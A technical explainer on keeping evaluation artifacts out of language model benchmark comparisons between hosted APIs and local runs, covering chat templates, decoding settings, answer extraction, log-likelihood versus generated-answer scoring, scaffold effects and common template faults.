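# Keeping evaluation artifacts out of language model comparisons across hosted APIs and local runs

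## How a benchmark score is produced, and where API and local runs can differ

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a benchmark score is an average of how well a model answers them. Researchers use these scores to compare models that they access in different ways. Some models run behind a hosted API, a network service that runs the model on someone else's machines and returns its output. Others have open weights, meaning the developer publishes the numbers adjusted during training (the weights) for anyone to download. In a local run, an evaluator runs downloaded weights on hardware and software they control.

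A benchmark score depends on more than the model's weights. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, treats a score as the product of a whole pipeline, which includes the wording of the prompt, the limit on the answer's length, the software that runs the model and the rule for extracting the answer. Running hosted models through one pipeline and local models through another can therefore produce evaluation artifacts, which are score differences that come from how the evaluator ran or scored the test rather than from what the models can do.

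### One question, from dataset record to table entry

The harness is the software that builds prompts, calls models, extracts answers and computes scores. Its work is easiest to follow on a single question. *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions about passages from scientific papers. One record concerns MemGPT, a system that gives a language model several stores of memory. The question is which component must act as go-between when information moves from the Archival Storage into the Working Context. The options are Queue Manager (A), Output Buffer (B), Function Executor (C) and Recall Storage (D), and the record gives C as the answer.

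The harness first fills in a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the parts that change. For T2S-Bench, the prompt contains the passage, the question, the lettered options and an instruction to reply with the word "Answer" in square brackets, followed by the letter. This required format is called the answer schema. Some benchmarks also put few-shot examples, which are solved questions of the same kind, before the real question, but T2S-Bench does not. Templates vary even for a single benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, found that four popular code libraries each used a different template for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions.

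A chat model takes as input a conversation with labelled speakers. The system message holds general directions, the user message holds the request, and the assistant message is the model's reply. In T2S-Bench, the system message instructs the model to output only the final answer in the required format. The model itself only continues a sequence of tokens, which are the words, word fragments, punctuation marks and control markers in its vocabulary. The chat template converts the messages into that sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used model library, compares two models built on Mistral-7B. One needs a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other needs a label for each speaker's role. According to the guide, either model would do drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates end with a marker that opens the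 assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message.

Now the model generates. The inference engine, the program that executes the weights (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama are examples), computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Decoding is the procedure for picking. If token *i* has raw score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

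exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

At temperature *T* = 1, the engine samples from the model's unchanged probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the top-scoring tokens, and at zero, by convention, the engine always takes the highest-scoring token. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of zero. The top-k and top-p settings discard unlikely tokens before sampling. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format.

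Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches the token limit. Stopping at the limit is called truncation, and it matters a lot for reasoning models, which produce reasoning tokens (working that comes before the visible answer). OpenAI counts these tokens against the output limit and says a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A response can therefore reach the limit before any of the visible answer appears.

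Suppose the model's output for the MemGPT question is the bracketed marker, a space and "C". The extractor, a rule or program that finds the final answer in the output, returns the text after the marker. The harness normalizes this text, for instance by removing the space, and compares it with the answer in the record. The two match, so exact match (EM) is 1. If the model had named the Function Executor instead of writing "C", a strict extractor would have found no letter. A harness that counts such parse failures as wrong would then score a correct answer as 0.

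Some T2S-Bench questions have several correct options, and EM gives no credit for choosing only some of them. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives partial credit. If the recorded answer is A and C and the model answers only A, precision is 1 (every option it chose was correct), recall is ½ (it chose half of the correct options), and F1 is 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ (1 + ½) = ⅔, while EM is 0. For a single-letter question like the one about MemGPT, EM and F1 are the same.

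The table entry is the mean score over all items. The benchmark's test set has 500 questions, so each one counts for 0.2 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match (EM) score of 81.4 percent means 407 exact answers.

Some harnesses use log-likelihood scoring instead of having the model write an answer. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options and take the most probable option as the model's choice. The harness needs access to those probabilities, so this method is simplest in a local run.

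### What the evaluator controls on each route

The evaluator controls the prompt text and the extraction and scoring of answers, whichever model is being tested. Most of the steps in between happen on the machine that runs the model.

In a local run, the evaluator chooses the checkpoint, an exact set of weights, including its revision and any quantization. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but can reduce quality somewhat. The evaluator also decides whether to apply the chat template. In lm-evaluation-harness, a common open-source harness, this is a command-line option described in the *Chat Templates* documentation.

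A commercial developer's API lets callers change only certain settings, sometimes only a few. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the Anthropic model as offered on Amazon's cloud service, states that temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, that top-k is not allowed and that reasoning is always on. Anthropic's *Migration guide* adds that the API returns an error if the caller tries to switch reasoning off, write the opening of the model's answer or force a tool call (a structured request to outside software). So an evaluator who runs local models at temperature zero, as many protocols require, cannot use that setting for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* states that support for parameters depends on the model, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a request for no reasoning.

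Third-party hosts run open-weight models on their own machines. The weights are public, but the evaluator has to rely on the host to report the revision and precision accurately, and may have no information about the inference engine. The response format can also vary. Together AI, for example, returns the reasoning in a separate field that has one of two names, depending on the model.

A router chooses which host serves each request. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the default choice is random, weighted by price, speed and reliability. Two questions from the same benchmark run can therefore reach different machines with different engines and quantization. A host may ignore a requested parameter that it does not support, unless the evaluator sets `require_parameters`. The evaluator can also pin a host or filter by quantization level, although the available levels include "unknown".

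| Stage | Local run | Developer's own API | Third-party host | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Evaluator chooses and keeps the exact files | Evaluator chooses a name; the provider can change what lies behind it | Evaluator chooses a published model; revision and precision rest on the host's word | As for a host, but the host can change between requests |
| Prompt text | Full control | Full control | Full control | Full control |
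| Chat template and tokens | Visible and adjustable | Evaluator sends messages and does not see the token sequence | Evaluator sends messages; the host's template may be out of date | Template may vary with the host |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Whatever the engine supports | Only what the model accepts | Only what the host supports | Hosts may ignore unsupported settings by default |
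| Reasoning | Full text visible; an off switch if the model has one | Often hidden or in summary; effort levels vary by model | Often visible, in a separate field | Varies with the host |
| Output limit | Evaluator sets it, within memory and context length | Evaluator sets it; hidden reasoning uses it up | Evaluator sets it; Epoch AI found hosts that stop earlier | OpenRouter uses only hosts that support the requested length |
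| Engine and hardware | Evaluator chooses and records both | Hidden | Host's choice, often undisclosed | Varies, unless the evaluator pins a host |
| Extraction and scoring | Full control | Full control | Full control | Full control |

APIs sometimes hide a model's reasoning by default. Anthropic's, for example, can return an empty reasoning field unless the caller asks for a readable summary. Even the summary gives the evaluator less than the full text that a local run would provide.

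For open-weight models, Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in results, ahead of the prompt.

### How close the scores can be

This matters because models often score close together. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compares five open-weight models run on a single laptop with four commercial API models on 34 classification tasks from political science. One task is to label whether a tweet by a member of Congress is uncivil, and another is to sort statements from party platforms into 21 policy topics. Every model labelled the same items, one per request, with 500 items in most tasks and about 300 in three of them. Hilbig scored yes/no tasks by the F1 of the positive class and tasks with several classes by the mean F1 across classes.

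Hilbig then compared the best API model with the best local model on each task. The API model led by 0.015 F1 on average, and the local model equalled or beat it on 9 of the 34 tasks. The averages for individual models were also close: 0.668 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.660 for GPT-5.5, 0.648 for Gemma 4 31B (running locally) and 0.647 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. F1 does not convert directly into a count of answers, but a 0.015 gap in accuracy on a 500-item task would be seven or eight items. An extractor that mishandled one model's usual phrasing could easily produce a gap of that size.

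Hilbig warns against ranking models on gaps of this size. To measure how much the averages depend on the choice of tasks, Hilbig resamples the 34 tasks with replacement many times and recomputes the differences (the bootstrap). GPT-5.5's lead of 0.012 over Gemma 4 31B has a 95 percent interval from −0.007 to 0.033, so a different set of tasks might have reversed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead of 0.020 over Gemma is more certain, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.038. Many leads within single tasks are too uncertain to rank the models, and Hilbig advises testing candidate models on labelled examples of the task at hand.

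These intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from running the models under different settings. The local models ran in Ollama with reasoning off, a limit of 1,024 output tokens and a request in the prompt for JSON, a standard text format for structured data. At least four of the five used 4-bit quantization. GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 2,000 tokens and a strict JSON schema set through the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a 2,000-token limit, with a forced tool call to fix the format. Resampling the tasks cannot show how much these differences affect the scores, because every resample contains them. Hilbig ran each item only once per model, so the intervals also leave out variation between repeated calls.

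Parse failures are unlikely to explain the API models' advantage, since only 95 of the 147,825 outputs were unusable. The reasoning setting is a more plausible cause. The advantage is very small on the simplest tasks (0.740 against 0.735) and grows to about 0.05 on tasks with many labels or several outputs per item, where extra reasoning might be expected to help. But the API models may also just be better at handling long coding instructions. To measure what the route itself contributes, an evaluator would need to run the same open-weight checkpoint through both the hosted and the local route. The study is good evidence about what a researcher with a laptop gives up by not paying for an API under ordinary settings, but weaker evidence about which models are more capable.

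Benchmark designers usually try to prevent such doubts by holding part of the pipeline fixed. Wang and colleagues use the same input text, question formatting, answer schema, and EM and F1 computation for API and open-weight models, so that differences in score mainly reflect capability. These controls cover the start and end of the pipeline. The following sections examine when that is enough and what an evaluator can do about the stages in between.

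## Choosing a comparison that is fair to every model

The controls that Wang and colleagues use rest on an assumption: a shared prompt and scoring rule must raise or lower every model's score by the same amount. To see what happens when they do not, it helps to write the score of model *m* in harness *h* as a sum (leaving chance variation aside):

score(*m*, *h*) = capability(*m*) + harness effect(*h*) + interaction(*m*, *h*).

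The harness effect is the amount by which a particular prompt, set of tools or scoring method shifts scores for models in general. The interaction is the extra shift for one model in particular. If models A and B run in the same harness, the gap between them is

capability(A) − capability(B) + interaction(A, *h*) − interaction(B, *h*).

The harness effect cancels because it is the same number in both scores. The interactions remain.

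Suppose A scores 70 with one prompt and 64 with another, while B scores 66 and 68.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| Model B | 66 | 68 | 67 |
| Mean | 68 | 66 | 67 |

Model A beats model B by 70 to 66 with prompt 1 and loses by 64 to 68 with prompt 2, although both models received identical prompts each time. The interaction between a model and a prompt is the score minus the model's mean and the prompt's mean, plus the overall mean. With prompt 1, that is 70 − 67 − 68 + 67 = 2 for A and −2 for B. Both models average 67 across the two prompts, so the four-point gap with each prompt is all interaction.

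Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to ten models in *Harness-Bench*. Dropping one model from the table changed another model's interaction from 4.62 points to 1.92. The formula is limited because its terms depend on which models and harnesses are tested. "Capability" here is only an average over those harnesses, since no score is independent of a harness.

### How large the interaction can be

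The clearest cases come from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The part of the harness that runs an agent is the scaffold. It supplies the tools, returns their output to the model and determines when to retry or stop. (Much of the literature calls the scaffold itself a harness.) Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models through the same four scaffolds on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. For two of the models, the numbers of tasks solved were:

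| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Treating the runs as independent samples gives each gap a standard error of roughly nine points, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. GPT's 19-task lead in PI is hard to put down to luck, as is the 38-point swing between the two scaffolds, which has a standard error of about 12. The evidence that the scaffold changes the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses the order.

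The transcripts suggest how the same rule can affect models so differently. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. This rule stopped 55 runs across the study's three benchmarks, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs returns nothing for the model to react to. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands and does well in PI.

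Other studies find much smaller scaffold effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in three scaffold settings, with 36 tasks and three attempts at each, and the models rank in the same order in every setting. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares two scaffolds on a single model, and eight of the twelve differences are within five points. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests compliance with banking conduct rules. One of its four models ranks first in one scaffold and last in another, but the test for an interaction between model and scaffold gives *p* = 0.07, which is only suggestive.

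Sensitivity also varies widely between models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, GLM-5.1's pass rate changes by at most 0.009 between scaffolds and Claude Opus 4.8's by 0.225. An evaluator therefore cannot assume the size of the interaction in advance. A change of harness might erase a three-point lead, though most changes will not erase a 30-point one. Hilbig's comparison of API and local models depended on gaps of less than three points.

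### The case for identical conditions

One response is to hold everything fixed anyway. The best argument for this is that developers who choose their own conditions can favor their own models. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 academic subjects, and compared this with a score for GPT-4. Gemini had used an elaborate reasoning method, while GPT-4 had used an ordinary prompt with five solved examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%.

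Mai and Liang give this as a reason for standard prompts in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. HELM is Stanford's framework for running many models through the same benchmarks. They tested 25 models with the same five examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompts. All eight models available only through an API scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average and by as much as 5.0. The 17 open-weight models scored, on average, half a point higher than reported.

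This may be because the developers of the closed models reported scores from flattering setups that HELM did not use, or because HELM's prompt, which required a bare letter as the answer, suited those models badly. Mai and Liang's account gives the second explanation some support. HELM aims to give every model the same prompt, but they had to make exceptions for Claude 3, which answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to reply with a single letter, and for Claude 2, whose API rejected any prompt that was not in its own speaker format.

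For agents, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue for testing every model with the same scaffold and environment. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air conditions fixed so that only the wing varies. They also reject using a vendor's own agent as the common scaffold, because a vendor optimizes its agent for its own model. A rival model's score would then partly measure how well it works with a scaffold designed for another model.

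The second point is strong. In *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 passes 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. But the wind tunnel analogy doesn't fully support Zhu and colleagues' claim that score differences reflect the models as long as every model uses the same scaffold. A wing that does better at one airspeed may do worse at another, so testing at one speed doesn't show which wing is better in general. Their claim follows only if interactions between model and scaffold are small.

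Identical conditions limit tuning to the test. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points above the average, so reporting it makes the model look more capable than it is. A rival model tested with only one prompt gets no such advantage. This is one reason Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models and warns that customizing it for each model risks optimizing for the evaluation itself.

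Standards also become outdated. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public code repositories. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, and the group re-ran key models so that old and new results would not mix. More generally, Zhu and colleagues propose numbering each version of the standard and never comparing scores across versions.

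### The case for each model's best conditions

The opposing view is that a score obtained with an unsuitable setup does not measure the model at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) states that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure." Under-elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can do. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattack exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier context as the interaction grew longer. A standard scaffold without that feature would have understated the model's ability.

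Such losses can be large. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Earlier differences were larger. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with Epoch AI's tools, against the 57.6% that DeepSeek reported with a scaffold called Agentless. They found that some models often failed to call the tools they were given, which ended the attempt. The leaderboard does not distinguish this failure from being unable to fix the bug.

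SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the leading models well. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard had eight models between 93.4% and 97.0%, all run in the same small standard scaffold. OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that the tasks may have been in models' training data, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The Terminal-Bench 4 results suggest that scaffold effects remain large where tasks are still hard.

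Like the scaffold, the request format can affect results. Nearly every host accepts requests in the style of OpenAI's Chat Completions, so it is the obvious shared interface for hosted and local models. Epoch AI cites two developers who report better results with their own interfaces. OpenAI found improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. MiniMax found a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations with tool use. Both companies have an interest in steering users to their own interfaces, and neither figure measures the effect on other models. A plausible cause is that some formats return a model's earlier reasoning to it after each tool call and others drop it. If so, an evaluator who uses the common format for every model would deprive some models of part of their earlier reasoning.

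Li and colleagues found that models often did not score highest in their vendor's own product. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but on the third it scored 7.9 points lower there than in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex. Someone therefore has to search for each model's best conditions, and searching on the test items brings back the problem of tuning. A search also favors the model whose developer has the most time and money for it.

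OpenAI's guidance resolves part of the dispute by tying the setup to the claim. To show that one model outperforms another under a shared setup, the evaluator keeps tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one scaffold or a small set chosen in advance. To show how well a system can perform, the evaluator uses the strongest credible setup for it. If the optimized setups differ, the report should call the result a comparison of systems. This distinction seems right, because someone choosing between a paid API and a local model usually wants the comparison of systems, while a researcher who wants to attribute a gap to the weights needs the shared setup. However, the guidance also suggests Codex as a possible common scaffold for coding agents, and the *PolyWorkBench* result for Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reason to be wary of that.

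### Equal tuning on held-out items

A compromise is to let each model have its own setup but give every model the same amount of tuning. The evaluator sets aside some items for development and never reports scores on them. Each model gets the same number of trials on those items, with prompts or scaffolds drawn from the same list. The evaluator picks each model's best setup by its development score, freezes it, and runs the test items once. Because the test items play no part in the choice, a prompt that scored well on the development items by luck gets no benefit from that luck in the test score, on average.

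Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with six models and seven benchmarks in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They started from HELM's standard prompts, then used two automatic optimizers that try out instructions and solved examples. One optimizer had 16 trials and the other 13. Both used only training data, with at most 100 items for choosing between candidate prompts.

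Tuning the prompt helped some models far more than others. Averaged over the benchmarks, the small open-weight model Qwen3 4B scored 12.6 points higher with its best prompt than with HELM's, while o3 Mini, a reasoning model accessed through an API, gained 2.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 76.1% with the second optimizer.

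Most of the gain came from asking the models to reason step by step, which raised the average over all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. The optimizers added almost nothing to that. Perhaps HELM's direct-answer prompt had lowered the scores of models that do not reason unless asked, while o3 Mini reasoned either way.

The study's headline comparisons are weaker than its design because they use each model's highest test score among the five prompting methods. This reintroduces selection on the test, though only among five candidates. The reversal on MMLU-Pro does not depend on this selection, since Claude leads under all three methods that prompt for reasoning. But each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the lead is modest.

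Yao and colleagues tested how much models gain from individually chosen scaffolds over a well-chosen shared one. They used training tasks to choose one scaffold for all ten models and one for each model, then compared the results on other tasks. Choosing individually raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. It changed the mean score, which gives partial credit, by at most 0.14 points in either direction. A shared scaffold can therefore be nearly as good as individual ones on average, provided the evaluator picks it with all the models in mind. *When Agents Fail* (2026) recommends choosing the scaffold that brings every model close to its own best score.

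Equal effort does not remove every difference. A local model may have settings to tune, such as temperature, that a hosted one does not expose, so the two searches cover different settings even with the same number of trials. The evaluator should still publish the untuned results. In the example at the start, tuning would pick prompt 1 for A and prompt 2 for B, and A would lead by 70 to 68. The untuned results show that A leads by four points with one shared prompt and trails by four with the other, which gives readers reason to be cautious about the two-point lead.

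### Generated answers or log-likelihood scoring

On multiple-choice benchmarks there is an earlier choice to make, between generated answers and log-likelihood scoring. The two can rank the same models differently.

Log-likelihood scoring has several forms. Let *q* be the prompt. In letter scoring, the harness computes log P(letter | *q*) for each of A, B, C and D and takes the highest. In full-option scoring, it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens *t*₁ … *t*ₙ in an option's text:

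*S* = Σⱼ log P(*t*ⱼ | *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ⱼ₋₁).

An option's score *S* is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so longer options tend to score lower. Length-normalized scoring corrects for this by dividing *S* by the number of tokens *n* or the number of characters *c*. Suppose the correct option has four tokens and *S* = −4.8, while a wrong one has two tokens and *S* = −3.0. Full-option scoring picks the wrong option, but the per-token scores are −1.2 and −1.5, so normalized scoring picks the correct one. Dividing by characters has the advantage that the character count does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

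*Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to four open-weight models with the same prompts. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, letter scoring put Mistral-7B ahead of the much larger Llama2-70B by 64.6% to 61.2%, but full-option scoring put Llama2-70B ahead by 65.4% to 54.0%. On the medical questions of MedQA, full-option scores ranged from 28.4% to 50.8%, but letter scores all fell between 22.9% and 25.1%, so a reader who saw only the letter scores would conclude that the models knew equally little medicine.

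No single formula is right for every benchmark, either. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard for evaluating base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. For each of ten benchmarks, it fixes the question format, five hand-picked examples and the scoring formula, and gives a reason for each choice. Dividing an option's log-probability by its number of characters gave all 15 test models their best result on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage. On OpenBookQA, the best formula for all 15 was log P(option | *q*) − log P(option | "Answer:"), which discounts options to which the model assigns high probability even without the question.

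Scores can also depend heavily on whether the prompt lists the answer options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one leaderboard had Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B almost level at 59.4 and 60.2. It used the cloze format, in which the model sees only the question and the harness scores each option's text as a continuation. Meta reported 67.6 and 78.6 for the same models, using prompts that listed the options with letters. Both sources put 25 examples in the prompt. Smaller base models often cannot use the lettered format, so the OLMES standard reports each model's score from whichever of the two formats suits it better.

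Most of these methods don't work with hosted chat models. The formulas need probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies. A local engine can compute these, but a chat API generates a reply instead. If the API returns probabilities at all, they typically cover only the tokens it generated and a few of the most likely alternatives. That can be enough for letter scoring if all the letters are among the alternatives, but not for scoring whole options. Mai and Liang gave up token probabilities for HELM's MMLU runs because many APIs, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not return them.

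Reasoning also makes log-likelihood scoring harder when the caller cannot switch it off, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the first tokens are then reasoning rather than an answer letter. Some APIs, such as Anthropic's, do not let the caller write the start of the reply, so an evaluator cannot place an option's text there. The practical choice for comparing hosted and local models is therefore to score generated answers from both. Log-likelihood scores are still useful for comparing local base models with each other or for checking a local result, but an evaluator should not compare a local model's log-likelihood score with a hosted model's generated-answer score.

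### Two cases where the scoring method decided the result

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the code. Three implementations of MMLU were in use, and their prompts differed slightly. For instance, one left out the line naming the subject, and two put "Question:" before the question.

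The scoring differed more. The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM took the model's most likely next token and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. If that token was some other word, HELM marked the answer wrong even when the original code would have marked it correct because the right letter was the most probable of the four. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which at the time compared the probabilities of complete answers, each with its letter and text.

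| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B was the best of the tested models under the EleutherAI harness and third under the other two. Applying the same correction to every model could not have fixed this, because switching from the original code to the EleutherAI harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 14.8 points and raised Falcon-7B's by 9.6. The weaker models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter, and somewhat better when the option's text counted too. Perhaps they knew some answers but had not learned to link them to letters. The prompts also differed slightly, so the table does not perfectly isolate the effect of scoring,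 but wording was probably not the main cause, because HELM and the original code agreed closely. EleutherAI's harness later changed to match the original implementation.

Verma ran a more recent version of the experiment on Qwen3-14B, using the same weights and 1,000 MMLU questions for every method. Three of the four methods gave similar results. Generated answers with the chat template scored 77.2% without examples and 75.2% with five. Log-likelihood scoring of the options, with five examples and no chat template, gave 75.8%. With five examples, generating and scoring therefore differed by only 0.6 points, well within sampling error.

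The fourth method gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. It applied the chat template and then compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the model's reply. Under that template the model did not reliably begin its reply with a letter, so the harness was comparing four tokens that did not fit that position. The run would not have shown an error, because log-likelihood scoring always yields a choice and so never produces a parse failure.

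Verma then compared generated answers with log-likelihood scoring behind the chat template on two more model families. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, compared with about 56 for Qwen3-14B. Verma did not isolate the cause, which could be the templates, how each model tokenizes letters, or the models' later training. Validating the method on Mistral-7B would not have revealed the problem with Qwen3-14B. Verma therefore recommends checking each new model family by hand on a small sample before the full run, to confirm that the answer appears at the position the harness scores.

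## Giving every model the same prompt

After deciding to score generated answers from every model, an evaluator needs to send them all the same prompt. This can mean sending the same text, the same messages or the same tokens, but for chat models only sending the same messages is workable.

### Text, messages and tokens

Sending every model the same text means sending an identical string of characters, including control markers. This suits base models, but chat models need their own markers. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the chat templates of five open-weight models, and no two match, so a single fully formatted string could suit at most one of the five. DeepSeek-7B-Chat's template labels the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant", while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's requires special start and end markers.

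Models with different tokenizers cannot receive the same tokens, because each tokenizer has its own vocabulary and splits text differently. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 4.69 bytes per token for Solar Open on Korean output, compared with 3.45 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. At those rates, a 1,000-byte Korean passage would take about 213 tokens in Solar Open and 290 in gpt-oss.

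Giving every model the same prompt means sending the same messages, with the same roles and content in the same order. Each model's own template then converts them into tokens, so the control tokens will differ, as they should. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a model family in which the two larger models have a different template from the two smaller ones. With reasoning switched off, the larger models' template adds an empty reasoning block before the reply, so the text that opens the reply takes 14 tokens instead of 10. The study kept each model's published template because giving the smaller models the other one would have introduced a pattern absent from their training, which is a bigger change than the one it removes.

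### From one record to every model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Store each benchmark item once, with its question, its options in a fixed order, its answer and any few-shot examples.
2. Turn the record into messages once, before calling any model, and save the result.
3. Compute a hash of the saved messages. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one space changes. Log it with every request, so that a difference between the hosted and local runs shows up at once.
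4. Send the saved messages to every model and let its own chat template apply exactly once.

For the MemGPT question from T2S-Bench, step 2 produces two messages, one system and one user.

For a hosted model, the harness sends both messages and the model's name in a Chat Completions request. The provider's server applies the template, a step the evaluator can't see. The response contains the model's reply and, usually, the number of prompt tokens.

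For the local run, the simplest method is to start a server that accepts the same requests as the hosted API. vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server* guide shows OpenAI's client library sending requests to such a server with only the address and model name changed. The server takes the template from the model's tokenizer files, wraps the two messages in it, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn and tokenizes the result. If the model has no template, chat requests return an error, so the evaluator notices the problem.

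An evaluator who doesn't want to run a server can do the same conversion with `apply_chat_template`, a function in Hugging Face's library. Converting the messages into a string with one program and tokenizing the string with another is risky, because both programs may add control tokens.

### How template faults arise

Many models expect a single beginning-of-sequence token at the start of the input. The contributor nike00811 (2025), in *llm.chat bos token duplicate*, reported how one vLLM function produced two. The function first applied the template, which put the token into the string. It then tokenized the string, and the tokenizer added another. The default settings of the vLLM server invite the same mistake. Its chat endpoint (vLLM) adds no start token beyond the template's, but its completions endpoint, which takes a plain string, adds one by default. A harness that sends an already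 templated string to the completions endpoint therefore doubles the token. llama.cpp had a similar fault, which its developers fixed in *common : fix double bos*. To avoid the problem, Hugging Face recommends letting the template function do the tokenizing too. (The section on inference engines covers what a doubled token costs.)

A missing assistant marker usually comes from calling Hugging Face's `apply_chat_template` directly without setting `add_generation_prompt=True`. vLLM's chat endpoint adds the marker by default.

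Templates can also add text that the evaluator never wrote. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates of two model families. Given the same user message, Dream-7B's template inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant", while LLaDA-8B's does not. An evaluator can usually prevent this by including a system message in the saved messages, because such templates typically insert the default only when the caller supplies none.

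Dates inserted by a template are harder to spot. Max de Bayser, who updated vLLM's support for Meta's models in 2025, noted that Meta's newer template no longer included a sentence with the knowledge cutoff and the current date. In a comparison of an older Meta model with a newer one, only the older model would thus receive the date, and its prompt could change from one day to the next.

Some templates let the caller turn reasoning on or off. OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* documentation gives the example `{"enable_thinking": false}`, passed in the `chat_template_kwargs` field. This field is not part of OpenAI's API, so a harness written for hosted models may never send it. The local model then uses its template's default, which may be the opposite of what the evaluator intended.

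System messages can also fail to reach the model. In the discussion thread *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a vLLM user sent several system messages and concluded that the model's default template was dropping some of them. In T2S-Bench, the system message includes an instruction to output only the final answer. Without it, the score might fall because replies would be longer and harder to parse. If any model in a comparison doesn't support system messages, the evaluator can put the instructions in the user message for every model.

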